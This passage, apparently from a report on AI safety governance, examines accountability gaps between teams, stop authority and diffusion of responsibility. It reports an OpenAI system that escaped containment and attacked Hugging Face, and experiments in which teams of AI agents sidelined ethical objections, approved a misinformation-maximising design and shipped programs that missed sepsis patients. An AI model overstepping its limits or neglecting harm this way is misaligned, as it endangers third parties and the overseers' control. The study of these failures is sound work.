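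For the cyber requirement, the engineers who build the filters could work in the research organization, along with most of the people who study how models misbehave, but the person who decides whether the filters count as verified should work outside it. That person also needs a budget to run their own attacks, a different model and test set from the builders', access to the staff who know what wasn't tested, and pay that doesn't depend on the release date.

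OpenAI could do this without reversing the July move. Its Safety Advisory Group already reviews the evidence on each model. OpenAI would have to fill most of the group's seats with people who work outside research, give the group a budget for its own tests, and drop the rule that lets leadership decide without it.

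## How responsibility gets lost between teams

A danger can go unaddressed when two teams each assume the other is dealing with it. Reporting lines don't prevent this, because they determine who can overrule a safety team, not which team must deal with a given danger. After an accident, investigators may trace the harm to the company's work and still find that nobody had both the duty and the power to prevent it. This accountability gap can occur even in a company whose safety staff are honest, competent and independent.

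### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the excuse that bugs are unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer, and software companies' practice of owning a product while disclaiming liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues including Nissenbaum, extended the problem of many hands to machine learning.

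In computing, no single person in a company makes all the development decisions. Different groups write different parts of a program, and the program relies on other programs and on hardware that may also be faulty. Machine learning further divides the work by stage, with one group defining the task and choosing the data, others training and testing the model, and another monitoring it in use. Developers also build on existing models, each made by many people.

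Cooper and colleagues think tracing a harm through all this is difficult but possible. But Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues argue in *No One to Blame* (2026) that under some arrangements, no amount of effort can make anyone accountable unless the arrangement changes. This difference matters less than it seems for a company's internal division of work, because managers can change the arrangement.

The person responsible for a harm can be the one who caused it, the one who had the duty to prevent it, the one who had the power to prevent it, or the one who must answer for it afterwards. Suppose an agent inside an AI company breaks into another firm's computers through a tool that nobody monitors. The engineer who connected the tool helped cause the break-in. The manager of the safeguard team had the duty to make sure that monitoring covered every tool, but only the head of infrastructure could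 have disconnected the tool. The chief executive will have to explain the incident to regulators. All four may have acted in ways that seemed reasonable at the time.

Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which someone must explain their conduct to a forum, such as a court or an oversight committee, that can question and judge them and may impose sanctions. People can be held accountable because of their rank, their money or their ability to explain, even if they did not directly cause the harm. This is often sensible. For example, a chief executive should answer for the company. But it means that a company can always produce someone to answer for a harm, even if nobody was in a position to prevent it.

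*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The proposal covers separate companies in a supply chain, but knowledge matters just as much between teams within one company. A manager who has the duty and the power to stop a dangerous release will still let it through if nobody tells them about the danger.

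The table applies these distinctions to the cyber requirement.

| Gap | What is missing | How the cyber requirement could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard that no team owns | Duty | A model and a tool each pass their own tests, but nobody tests them together |
| A duty without the power to act | Power | The risk owner learns that a filter is weak but cannot delay the release |
| Knowledge lost at a handover | Knowledge | The evaluators' warning about one kind of attack never reaches the operators |
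| A change made after approval | A new decision | Engineers give an approved model more access without telling the requirement's owners |

### A hazard that no team owns

Suppose a model scores just below the cyber threshold, so the requirement does not apply to it. The infrastructure team then connects it to a program that scans networks for weaknesses. Security engineers use such programs every day, and the team has checked this one's permissions. But with the scanner, the model can break into computers it could not break into alone. Nobody was responsible for the combination, because the evaluators were responsible only for the model and the infrastructure team only for the scanner.

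Safety engineers have long known about this kind of hazard. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a review of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) stress that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. They criticise developers for treating a model's benchmark results as evidence that the whole system is safe.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also depended on a combination of choices. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced exploitation, reduced its tendency to refuse cyber tasks, and relied on containment that failed. The first two choices are reasonable in a test of hacking ability, but only if the containment holds. The paper does not say which teams made these choices, so a single manager may have been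 responsible for all three. If different teams made them, someone needed the job of asking what would happen if the containment failed while the system was less likely to refuse.

*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence that organisations leave no one responsible for such hazards. The researchers interviewed 45 people from 28 organisations who worked on machine-learning products, mostly data scientists and software engineers. They mapped which team was responsible for what, compared the interviews with earlier research, and sent the participants a draft. Ten replied, and all broadly agreed with it.

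Teams that built models often said their responsibility ended once they had delivered a model tested for accuracy. In several organisations, the product team had not planned to test the whole product either, or tested it only informally. Some established software companies gave this testing to a quality assurance department that had never tested a machine-learning product. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how their products performed in use, and many had not decided beforehand who would do this monitoring.

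Model teams rarely received requirements beyond accuracy and data security, so they usually did not feel responsible for testing anything else, such as speed or fairness. A team will probably not test for a hazard that no requirement mentions, unless somebody has the separate job of looking for missing requirements.

Nahar and colleagues deliberately recruited most participants from outside the big technology companies, which they found tended to assign responsibilities more clearly. Their interviews also predate today's AI agents. The study is good evidence that this gap occurs in ordinary machine-learning projects, but it cannot show how often it occurs at a frontier developer.

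### Why engineers think it is somebody else's job

In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) examined how AI developers think about responsibility. They interviewed 27 people, including employees of eight companies, university researchers and open-source contributors. The participants readily acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, but they nearly always saw preventing it as the job of someone outside their own team.

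One engineer was building machine translation demonstrations from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework he used because it was open source. He also did not consider correcting biased translations his job, because he expected the next engineer to know about bias and thought the client had final responsibility. Another participant compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment. A customer had used the pipe to make gun barrels, and he did not see how he could have stopped that.

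Widder and Nafus attribute much of this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that people can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Large programs would be very hard to write without it, but developers who get used to ignoring how a neighbouring module works may also start to ignore its effects on people. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality products for defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers, because he could then "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

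These interviews show how engineers explain their choices but cannot establish that modular software causes the attitude. Engineers who never meet their users might think this way however they organised the code, and many participants also had a commercial reason not to raise awkward questions. Widder and Nafus found some participants through personal contacts and referrals, and only one participant was a woman.

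They also found exceptions. Members of a team developing a body scanner tried it on themselves and talked openly about how it could upset people. The participant who described this credited the team's good relationships rather than any company procedure. AI developers can easily let engineers experience the systems they build, but this works better for harms the engineers can feel themselves, such as the embarrassment of a body scan, than for harms to strangers, such as a cyberattack.

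The newer study by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that the problem has persisted. They reanalysed 27 interviews from an earlier project on AI accountability, with 13 technical experts, seven legal experts and seven who studied the social side of AI. They coded 23 passages as describing responsibility becoming diluted within an organisation, and another 20 as describing people who had no contact with the relevant standards or no practical way to apply them. The second theme was absent from the academic papers they reviewed. One researcher coded all the transcripts, though the others reviewed the categories.

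These counts show how much material supports each theme, not how common the problem is. The researchers also turned their 20 themes into a checklist and tried it on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, where they detected 17 of the 20 conditions. The result may be accurate, since one OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer and nobody could identify its operator for more than a week. But OpenClaw was the only case they tried, and they chose it because it seemed a good illustration. A better test would include a system that most people consider well governed.

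Engineers may also leave a danger for others to handle because of how people behave in groups, which is a separate cause from how a company divides its work.

### A duty without the power to act

Naming an owner for each hazard closes the first gap, but it can open another if the owner lacks the authority to fix the problem. For example, a company might make the manager of the safeguard team the risk owner for its cyber filter. Tests then show that a patient attacker can get past the filter, and the manager needs two more weeks and more computing power to fix it. The head of product controls the release date, and the head of infrastructure controls the computing power. The company can tell regulators who owns the risk, but the manager can do little except warn colleagues who may have other priorities.

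Nguyen and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" for cases where somebody is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. It is one of the least documented themes in their study, with only three interview passages and three from the literature. Kroll and colleagues list safety reviews without veto power as one sign of bad incentives in AI companies. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a partial example.

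Older research on ethics staff supports the same conclusion. Widder and Nafus, citing a 2019 study by Metcalf and colleagues, report that people who "own" ethics programmes at technology companies have limited ability to bring about change. Their own interviews show that the duty can fall to someone who lacks even the relevant information. One participant had to complete a privacy questionnaire that asked how his company secured its storage, which only the IT department knew. Another was asked about the wider business and felt that answering would exceed his authority.

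In a third case, executives cancelled two large contracts over ethical concerns, and a participant on the affected team learned of it from an announcement. He agreed with the decision but wished he could have been involved. The executives had the power to prevent the harm and used it, so an organisation can act responsibly without giving every engineer a vote. But engineers who never see how such decisions are made do not learn which concerns are worth reporting.

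This research concerns privacy, bias and the choice of customers more than catastrophic risks. Safety staff at a frontier developer may have more influence because executives and governments take the risks more seriously. But they may also face stronger opposition, because delaying a frontier model costs far more than changing a questionnaire.

People without formal power sometimes use what informal influence they have. One engineer whom Widder and Nafus interviewed was assigned a project the client called "object tracking". When she watched the videos, she saw garment workers on 15-hour shifts and realised that the system could penalise them for resting. Her team gave the project low priority until the client lost interest. This worked, but it left the decision to chance, and another supplier could have taken the job without hearing about the problem.

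Someone with little control can still take much of the blame. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Kroll and colleagues apply the term to the safety driver of an Uber test vehicle that hit and killed someone in 2018. The automated system had failed to recognise the victim, but prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver could have braked, but people who supervise automation for long periods tend to lose track of what is happening, so a company that relies on their constant attention has designed a weak safeguard. An employee who supervises hundreds of AI agents overnight would have the same difficulty, and probably less time to react.

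### Knowledge lost at a handover

Suppose the evaluators find that the cyber filter misses attacks spread over several conversations. They write this on page 30 of their report and recommend an alarm that compares conversations. The release team's summary gives the filter's high overall success rate but leaves out the exception. The operators then set up an alarm that examines each conversation separately. They were responsible for stopping such attacks and had the power to do so, but they never spoke to the evaluators, who knew how the attacks worked.

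Nahar and colleagues found many ordinary cases in which information did not reach the people who needed it. Data scientists often had to keep details about the data in their heads because nobody had written them down. At one organisation, poor documentation meant that departing employees took important knowledge with them, and the company lost a model. At another, the model and product teams had made different assumptions about the model's inputs and discovered this only late. When organisations did monitor a product in use, the people who had built the model could not always see the results.

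Information can also fail to reach the next team because nobody had it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why the users of an AI system may not know about its risks. A supplier may withhold the information, probably for commercial reasons, or may not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and become visible only in use. Better handover documents would help with the first of these problems, but they cannot include risks that nobody has identified, and finding those requires a joint test of the combined system.

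Poor records also make it harder to learn from an accident. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, argues that weak record-keeping helps create a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly blame another. Kroll and colleagues point out that software should be easy to trace, since programmers' tools automatically save every version of the code. These tools record what changed, but the reasons usually survive only in scattered notes, if at all. An investigator could find the line of code that turned off an alarm and still not know who decided the alarm was unnecessary, or what they had been told.

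More documentation can make a handover worse, because an important warning is easy to miss in a long report. Kroll and colleagues warn that a mass of irrelevant or incorrect documents can be worse than none. In the cyber example, the evaluators wrote the warning down, but it would have been more useful as a condition on the release that somebody had to meet or formally waive.

### A change that never returns for approval

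Boeing's 737 MAX is a well-known case of people relying on an approval after the approved system had changed. The aircraft's larger engines affected how it handled, so Boeing added MCAS, a software function that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing first intended it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, where it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The low-speed version no longer needed two different kinds of reading before it acted, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

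Boeing did not send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certification documents describing this change. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some of the FAA's flight-test staff had known about it, but that the information had not reached two groups that needed it, key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training.

Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing had offered regulators MCAS's successful record on a military tanker, the KC-46, as sufficient evidence of safety. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

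Boeing strengthened MCAS after the system had been assessed but before the FAA certified the whole aircraft, so the assessment was out of date. Some of the failure was deliberate. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. A rule that every change must go back for approval might not have stopped them from lying, but it could have required the design engineers to tell the certification and training officials directly. The officials would then not have had to rely on two people whose employer wanted to keep pilot training short.

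An AI developer makes such changes far more often. Suppose evaluators verify the cyber safeguards of a model that can only read web pages. A month later the product team lets the model run programs, and a month after that it lets the model keep files between sessions, approving each change as a minor feature. The requirement's owners hear of neither change, and the evaluation on file no longer matches the current system.

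Nahar and colleagues found that teams commonly changed the format or meaning of shared data without announcing it, and the people in other teams who depended on the data discovered this later. An expert quoted by Nguyen and colleagues asks whether a developer is still accountable for a model that has been learning from new data for six months. A company can avoid having to settle this after an accident by deciding beforehand which changes cancel an approval. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) recommends that the owner of each component approve its documentation and that teams track any changes to it.

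*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that under the EU AI Act, a company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A developer could apply the same principle internally by making any team that substantially changes an approved model responsible for getting it verified again. Both rules depend on what counts as substantial. Few product teams will volunteer that their new feature is a substantial change, and MCAS probably looked to many people at Boeing like a modest extension of an existing function.

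A team can also respond to a bad result by changing the test. Kroll and colleagues describe how a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank's bond investments. The bank's risk department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, as rates rose, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. A developer that changes how it scores its cyber evaluation after a bad result may have a sound technical reason, but the people who set the requirement should hear that reason before the developer rescores the model.

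### The objection from corporate liability

A company might argue that its internal arrangements are nobody else's concern. It is liable if its model causes harm, so it already has a reason to put the right people in charge. Outsiders know less about its work and could easily impose an organisation chart that looks good but works badly. On this view, society can hold a company responsible for an autopilot crash without knowing which employee was in charge of the sensor.

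In his paper on AI agents, DeBardeleben accepts part of this objection. He agrees that organisations should bear the liability because they decide whether to deploy a system and how much authority to give it. But he replies that liability acts on the company, and largely after something has gone wrong, so something else has to stop the harmful action before it happens. The company therefore has to turn its liability into controls, such as restricted permissions, independent approval and records for later review.

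The threat of liability also works before an accident happens, because a company that expects to pay for accidents will try to avoid them. But the company can act on that threat only through its employees, and the threat may reach the wrong ones. A product manager who ships an unsafe model may earn a bonus this year and work elsewhere by the time the lawsuit ends. Boeing's 2021 settlement was worth more than $2.5 billion, but it did not establish which managers should have made sure the MCAS assessments were up to date. Prosecutors also charged one of the technical pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

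Liability for AI is also less settled than the objection assumes. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* as a test of whether laws written for human conduct can deal, after the event, with breaches by a company's models and agents. The EU has extended strict liability to the makers of defective software, so an injured person does not have to prove negligence. Clearer rules like this should strengthen developers' incentives, but they would not help much with a catastrophe whose damages exceeded everything the developer owned, which is the kind of harm frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

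DeBardeleben contrasts AI agents with human operators, who know that a bad decision can damage their careers. That risk deters operators only if they know about a danger and can stop it. In the cyber example, the operators who never saw page 30 had no reason to worry, and the risk owner may have worried but could not delay the release. Tougher penalties would not have changed what either of them did, but they might have led the chief executive to check, before the release, whether the people responsible for the filter had the information and authority they needed.

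## Why teams of people and of AI agents leave safety to others

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each member of a group to do less about a danger, or nothing at all, because others could act too. It makes harm more likely, which is a separate problem from the difficulty of saying afterwards who was responsible, known as the problem of many hands. Diffusion of responsibility does not show up on an organisation chart, because it can occur even when every member has the duty, the power and the knowledge to act.

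### The seizure experiment

Psychologists took up the subject after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The New York Times reported that 38 witnesses had watched without helping, though later research questions that account. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) suggested that the number of witnesses was part of the explanation, whereas many commentators had blamed the apathy of city life. When several people are watching, they share both the pressure to help and the blame for not helping. A witness who cannot see what the others are doing can also assume somebody has already called for help.

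They tested this on students at New York University. Each student sat alone in a small room and talked about the problems of college life over an intercom, supposedly with other students. The other voices were recordings. In one, a young man mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he seemed to have one, choking and begging for help until his microphone cut out. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. The researchers varied how many other people the student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

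| Who the student thought could hear the victim | Students | Reported before the victim was cut off | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the student | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| The student and one other | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| The student and four others | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who thought they were alone with the victim eventually reported the seizure, but only 62 per cent of those who thought four others were also listening did. The groups were small, so the percentages are rough.

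The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still hesitating when the experiment ended and had never decided against helping. Students in the larger groups knew others were listening but felt this had made no difference to them. A manager who asks engineers whether they leave safety to their colleagues may therefore get an honest but wrong answer. Personality tests did not predict who would help, so hiring conscientious people may not be enough.

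For the victim, whether anyone helps matters more than whether a particular listener does. If each of *n* listeners independently helps with probability *p*, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A victim with one listener had an 85 per cent chance of help by the time his microphone cut out. With two listeners at 62 per cent each, the chance would be 86 per cent, and with five at 31 per cent each, 84 per cent. Four extra listeners would not have improved his chances, and he would have waited longer. After 45 seconds, about half the students who thought they were the only listener had gone for help, but none of those who believed four others were listening had.

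### Bystanders since 1968

Researchers have replicated the finding many times, usually with a smaller effect. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations on average, a small to medium effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when the bystanders knew one another.

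In an earlier experiment by Fischer's group, the presence of another person reduced helping much less when the emergency was more dangerous. According to the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50 per cent of the participants who were alone went to help her, against 6 per cent of those sitting with somebody else. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent. Fischer and colleagues attribute this to people recognising dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly, which makes them more likely to act.

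Bystanders in real street fights help much more often than the Genovese story suggests. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa in *Would I be Helped?*. At least one bystander tried to calm things down in 91 per cent of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would. This doesn't contradict the seizure experiment, because each person in a larger group can be less likely to help even though the group is more likely to include someone who does. But it is a good reason not to assume that large groups won't help.

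Dangers at an AI developer are seldom as obvious as a street fight, where everyone can see whether anybody has stepped in. An engineer may notice an odd line in a test log, or read a warning in a channel with 40 other members, without knowing whether it matters or whether anyone has followed it up. The engineer's position is closer to that of participants in the intercom experiment. Colleagues know one another, which should help, but none of these studies observed engineers at work, so the size of the effect in a company is a guess.

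### Adding more checkers

Organisations often respond to a danger by assigning more people to watch for it. After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. A single fault can defeat every layer of protection, for instance if one of the new guards is working with the thieves. Guards may also shirk because they count on each other. An organisation that feels better protected may also take more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

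Adding a checker lets more faults through only if shirking is severe. Suppose one careful checker misses 10 per cent of faults. If two less careful checkers each miss 20 per cent, together they miss only 4 per cent, provided their misses are unrelated. Each would have to miss more than about 32 per cent for the pair to do worse than the one careful checker. In practice that threshold would be lower, because reviewers' misses tend to have shared causes.

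*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as guards joined it and found a similar result. Shared failures made the system backfire, but overcompensation did not. Shirking mostly wasted effort and made the shared failures worse. Because the simulation was built on Sagan's own hypotheses, it can show that they are coherent but not how often they come true.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, points out that Sagan's argument applies to almost any decision about how many people to assign to safety-critical work. People may work less hard when others share the job, whereas a pump runs the same with or without a spare beside it.

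### Teams of AI agents

AI agents now do much of the engineering at some developers, so it matters whether agents also leave safety to one another. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. This figure is self-reported and measures the amount of code, not who made the important decisions. But when several agents share a large job, agents may also do much of the checking between its parts. Developers mostly test how a single model behaves with a single user. If teams of agents behave worse than their members do alone, those tests will understate the risk.

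*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these on cases in which American regulators took action against companies, such as a bank that raised its profits through discriminatory lending. In the other two, a software team built a program to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

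With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on the business goals and lower on ethics. An AI model graded the consultancy proposals against Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Single agents refused the work more often, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score, but refusals explained only about 22 per cent of the gap in ethics scores. People who graded 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also rated the teams' work as less ethical, at 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ratings agreed only moderately with the AI grader's.

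The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent divided the job, and any constraint it left out of an agent's instructions tended to disappear. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while those with a narrow one, such as financial projections, just did their assigned work. Some agents ignored colleagues' emails about ethics and then stopped writing to those colleagues, which cut the objectors out of the discussion.

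Reviewers also let problems through. In one run, an agent devised a news recommendation method that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method, but approved this one without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may suppress the checks that an agent working alone would make.

The gap varied by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it almost vanished in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size in the news task. The two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the instructions for sending emails.

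### One agent against nine

The transcripts show agents neglecting safety but cannot establish that neglect caused the gap. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much neglect contributed to the gap and to find what would prevent such neglect. They reused the two software tasks and some of the consultancy work. The two studies share several researchers and much of their data, so the newer one extends the older one but does not independently confirm it.

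Each standard team had one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager read the task, split it into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The coders could read and change files in a shared workspace but could not message each other. For comparison, a single agent did the whole task. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five.

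In the sepsis task, the agents had to write a program that uses a patient's record to decide whether to treat or discharge them. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and missing a case of sepsis is fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal was to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average.

No program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch 27 to meet the safety goal. Even with no false alarms, it would treat 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharge 73 at $500 each, for an average of $1,445 per patient. A program that stayed within $1,000 per patient could treat at most 14 patients, half of those with sepsis. The agents had to trade off deaths against cost, and the researchers measured their choice by the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught.

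In the news task, the program had to pick 50 articles from 90, half of which were misinformation. It was supposed to keep misinformation to 5 per cent of the list and attract five million views. These goals also conflicted, because misinformation drew most of the views. Neither goal was achievable with a full list, because only 45 articles were genuine and even the 50 most popular would have attracted about 4.3 million views.

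Teams running Mythos Preview scored 59 percentage points lower on the sepsis task than the same model working alone, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. Opus 4.7 lost 36 points and Opus 4.6 lost 35, while Opus 4.1 lost about 5 and Sonnet 4.6 about 1. The gap did not consistently grow with model capability across tasks. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others lost between 12 and 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how its model behaves alone, or even from how a team of the same model behaved on another task.

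### Attempts to close the gap

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many of the remedies that a human manager might try. They added review in three ways: a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing each other, or the manager reviewing everything. They tested each with and without telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap.

Making everyone responsible did not work reliably either. In this version, every coder's instructions made it personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and told it to fix any safety problem it saw, whoever had written the faulty part. Each coder had the duty and the power to act, but so did the seven others. A version that made the manager responsible and required coders to report concerns to it was no more reliable.

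Teams did better when the manager appointed one of the eight coders as safety lead, responsible for making the finished system meet the safety goal and free to change any file. In a separate arrangement, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work, and every coder received a copy. The table gives the average gain over the standard team, in percentage points, adjusted for differences between the models. The middle column covers what the agents did about safety problems.

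| Arrangement | Gain on sepsis | Share of the sepsis gain linked to testing, finding and fixing harm | Gain on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |
| Safety lead alone | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 (could be chance) |
| Written specification alone | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% | 4.3 |

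Combining the lead with the specification was the only remedy that worked fairly reliably. On the sepsis task, it brought every model's team up to the level of its single agents. On the news task, it closed about two thirds of the average gap, but teams running Opus 4.6 were still about 8 points short.

On its own, appointing a safety lead worked much less well on the news task than on the sepsis task, so it is not a general fix. Its effect on the sepsis task also varied between models. It added 79 points for Mythos Preview, raising the team's score above the single agent's, but added nothing for Opus 4.1.

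In the consultancy task, the researchers gave teams an independent ethics lead who had authority over them and sat outside the normal chain of delegation. With Opus 4.1, teams with this lead scored better on ethics than a single agent, and adding a written specification helped further. With the other models, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller to begin with. Comparisons on this task are also less reliable because the researchers had to exclude runs that produced no proposal, as many as 124 out of 150 in one case.

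### Did diffusion of responsibility cause the gap?

Sonnet 4.6, one of the five models in the experiment, also annotated every agent's transcript from every sepsis run. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real patient records, whether any had seen it miss sepsis patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. It also noted when an agent said that someone else should deal with the problem or argued that it did not need fixing. Teams running Mythos Preview were less likely than single agents to test the program, to discover harm, and to fix any harm they found.

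The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step. Single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on average. If this was because they tested, found and fixed more, a single agent and a team that did these things to the same extent should score about the same. The advantage fell to 18.4 points when the researchers allowed for testing, to 16.8 when they also allowed for discovery, and to 3.9 when they added attempted fixes. Together, the three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the advantage.

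The written specification improved the score by 15.2 points, but the behaviours accounted for only 6 per cent of that gain, and agents with the document did not test more or discover more harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification made each agent more cautious about its own part of the program. This would explain why it combines well with a safety lead, who improves the score mainly by finding and fixing problems in the program as a whole.

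The researchers acknowledge a serious weakness in this analysis. They can say that a safety lead caused teams to score higher on sepsis, because they assigned the arrangements at random, but they did not assign the testing and fixing and so cannot say that these caused the improvement. Causation may partly run the other way, because agents can only discover harm if their program is causing some. Among runs that were alike in testing and fixing, those with a discovery scored about 18 points lower.

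The researchers also gave the annotator each run's final score, so that it could recognise harm, and required an exact quotation for every behaviour it recorded. The quotations limit invention, but the score may still bias the annotator towards finding signs of a fix in runs that ended well. A second annotator without access to the results would have been a simple check.

The evidence was also much weaker on the news task, where the same three behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the single agent's advantage, a share that could be due to chance. In standard teams, an agent discovered harm in about 7 per cent of news runs, compared with 27 per cent of sepsis runs. Diffusion of responsibility may well explain much of the sepsis gap, but something else must account for most of the news gap.

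The term also covers more here than it did in 1968, when every student heard the seizure. A coding agent that never runs the whole program doesn't know that the program misses patients, which is closer to a hazard that no team owns. Only an agent that sees the harm and leaves it alone is behaving like a bystander. On the sepsis task, the single agent's advantage shrank most when the researchers accounted for attempted fixes. This suggests that bystander behaviour mattered, though the order in which they added the steps affects how much of the total is attributed to each.

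### How far this applies to human teams

All the models in the newer study came from Anthropic. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested a different weakness, conformity. It found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up correct answers when other models appeared to agree on a wrong one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. Model families respond differently to the presence of other models, so a remedy that works for Claude may do little for another family.

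The conflicts were artificial too. Real projects rarely set two goals that can't both be met, and a human team given such goals could tell the client. The safety score also rises with caution without limit. A program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis but cost four times the budget. The researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard, which is a reasonable way to test whether a team keeps its members' values, but that choice may not be right for a hospital.

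The agents had no bonuses, careers or impatient bosses. If teams can neglect safety without these pressures, removing production pressure from a human team may not be enough to prevent neglect. The inference is fairly weak, because the models may be copying workplace habits from the human writing they learned from, or may take a narrow instruction more literally than an engineer would. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that ignores its limits can also do damage.

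The experiments have an advantage over most evidence about human organisations, because researchers can repeat a task many times with AI agents and assign the arrangements at random. NASA could not fly Columbia's last mission 30 times with a technical authority and 30 times without one. The results are therefore a good source of ideas to test on people. The most promising idea is that telling everybody to look after safety can achieve little where naming one person achieves a lot. The seizure experiment fits this idea, since students who thought they were the only listener were the quickest to help.

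They are much weaker evidence on whether a safety lead should sit inside or outside the team. The lead on the software tasks was an ordinary coder, while the ethics lead on the consultancy task was independent, and nobody compared the two positions on the same task. Neither lead had a manager who wanted to release the product and could punish them for objecting. Both also had more power than most human safety staff. An engineer who can rewrite any colleague's work without asking rarely needs to persuade anyone, so a company that appoints a safety lead without that power should not expect gains as large as those on the sepsis task.

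## Who can stop a running system

Stop authority is the right to halt a training run, test or service that is already running. It is harder to exercise than the right to approve a release, because the system keeps acting while people decide. Someone has to see a warning, understand it, and have both the permission and the technical means to halt the work. Someone also has to decide when the work can restart. One engineer may do all of this in a small team, but at a large AI developer an alarm may reach a security engineer who does not know about the test that caused it, while the researcher who designed the test is asleep.

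The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what can happen when different people hold these parts. OpenAI described what its staff saw and decided in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### Eight weeks of warnings

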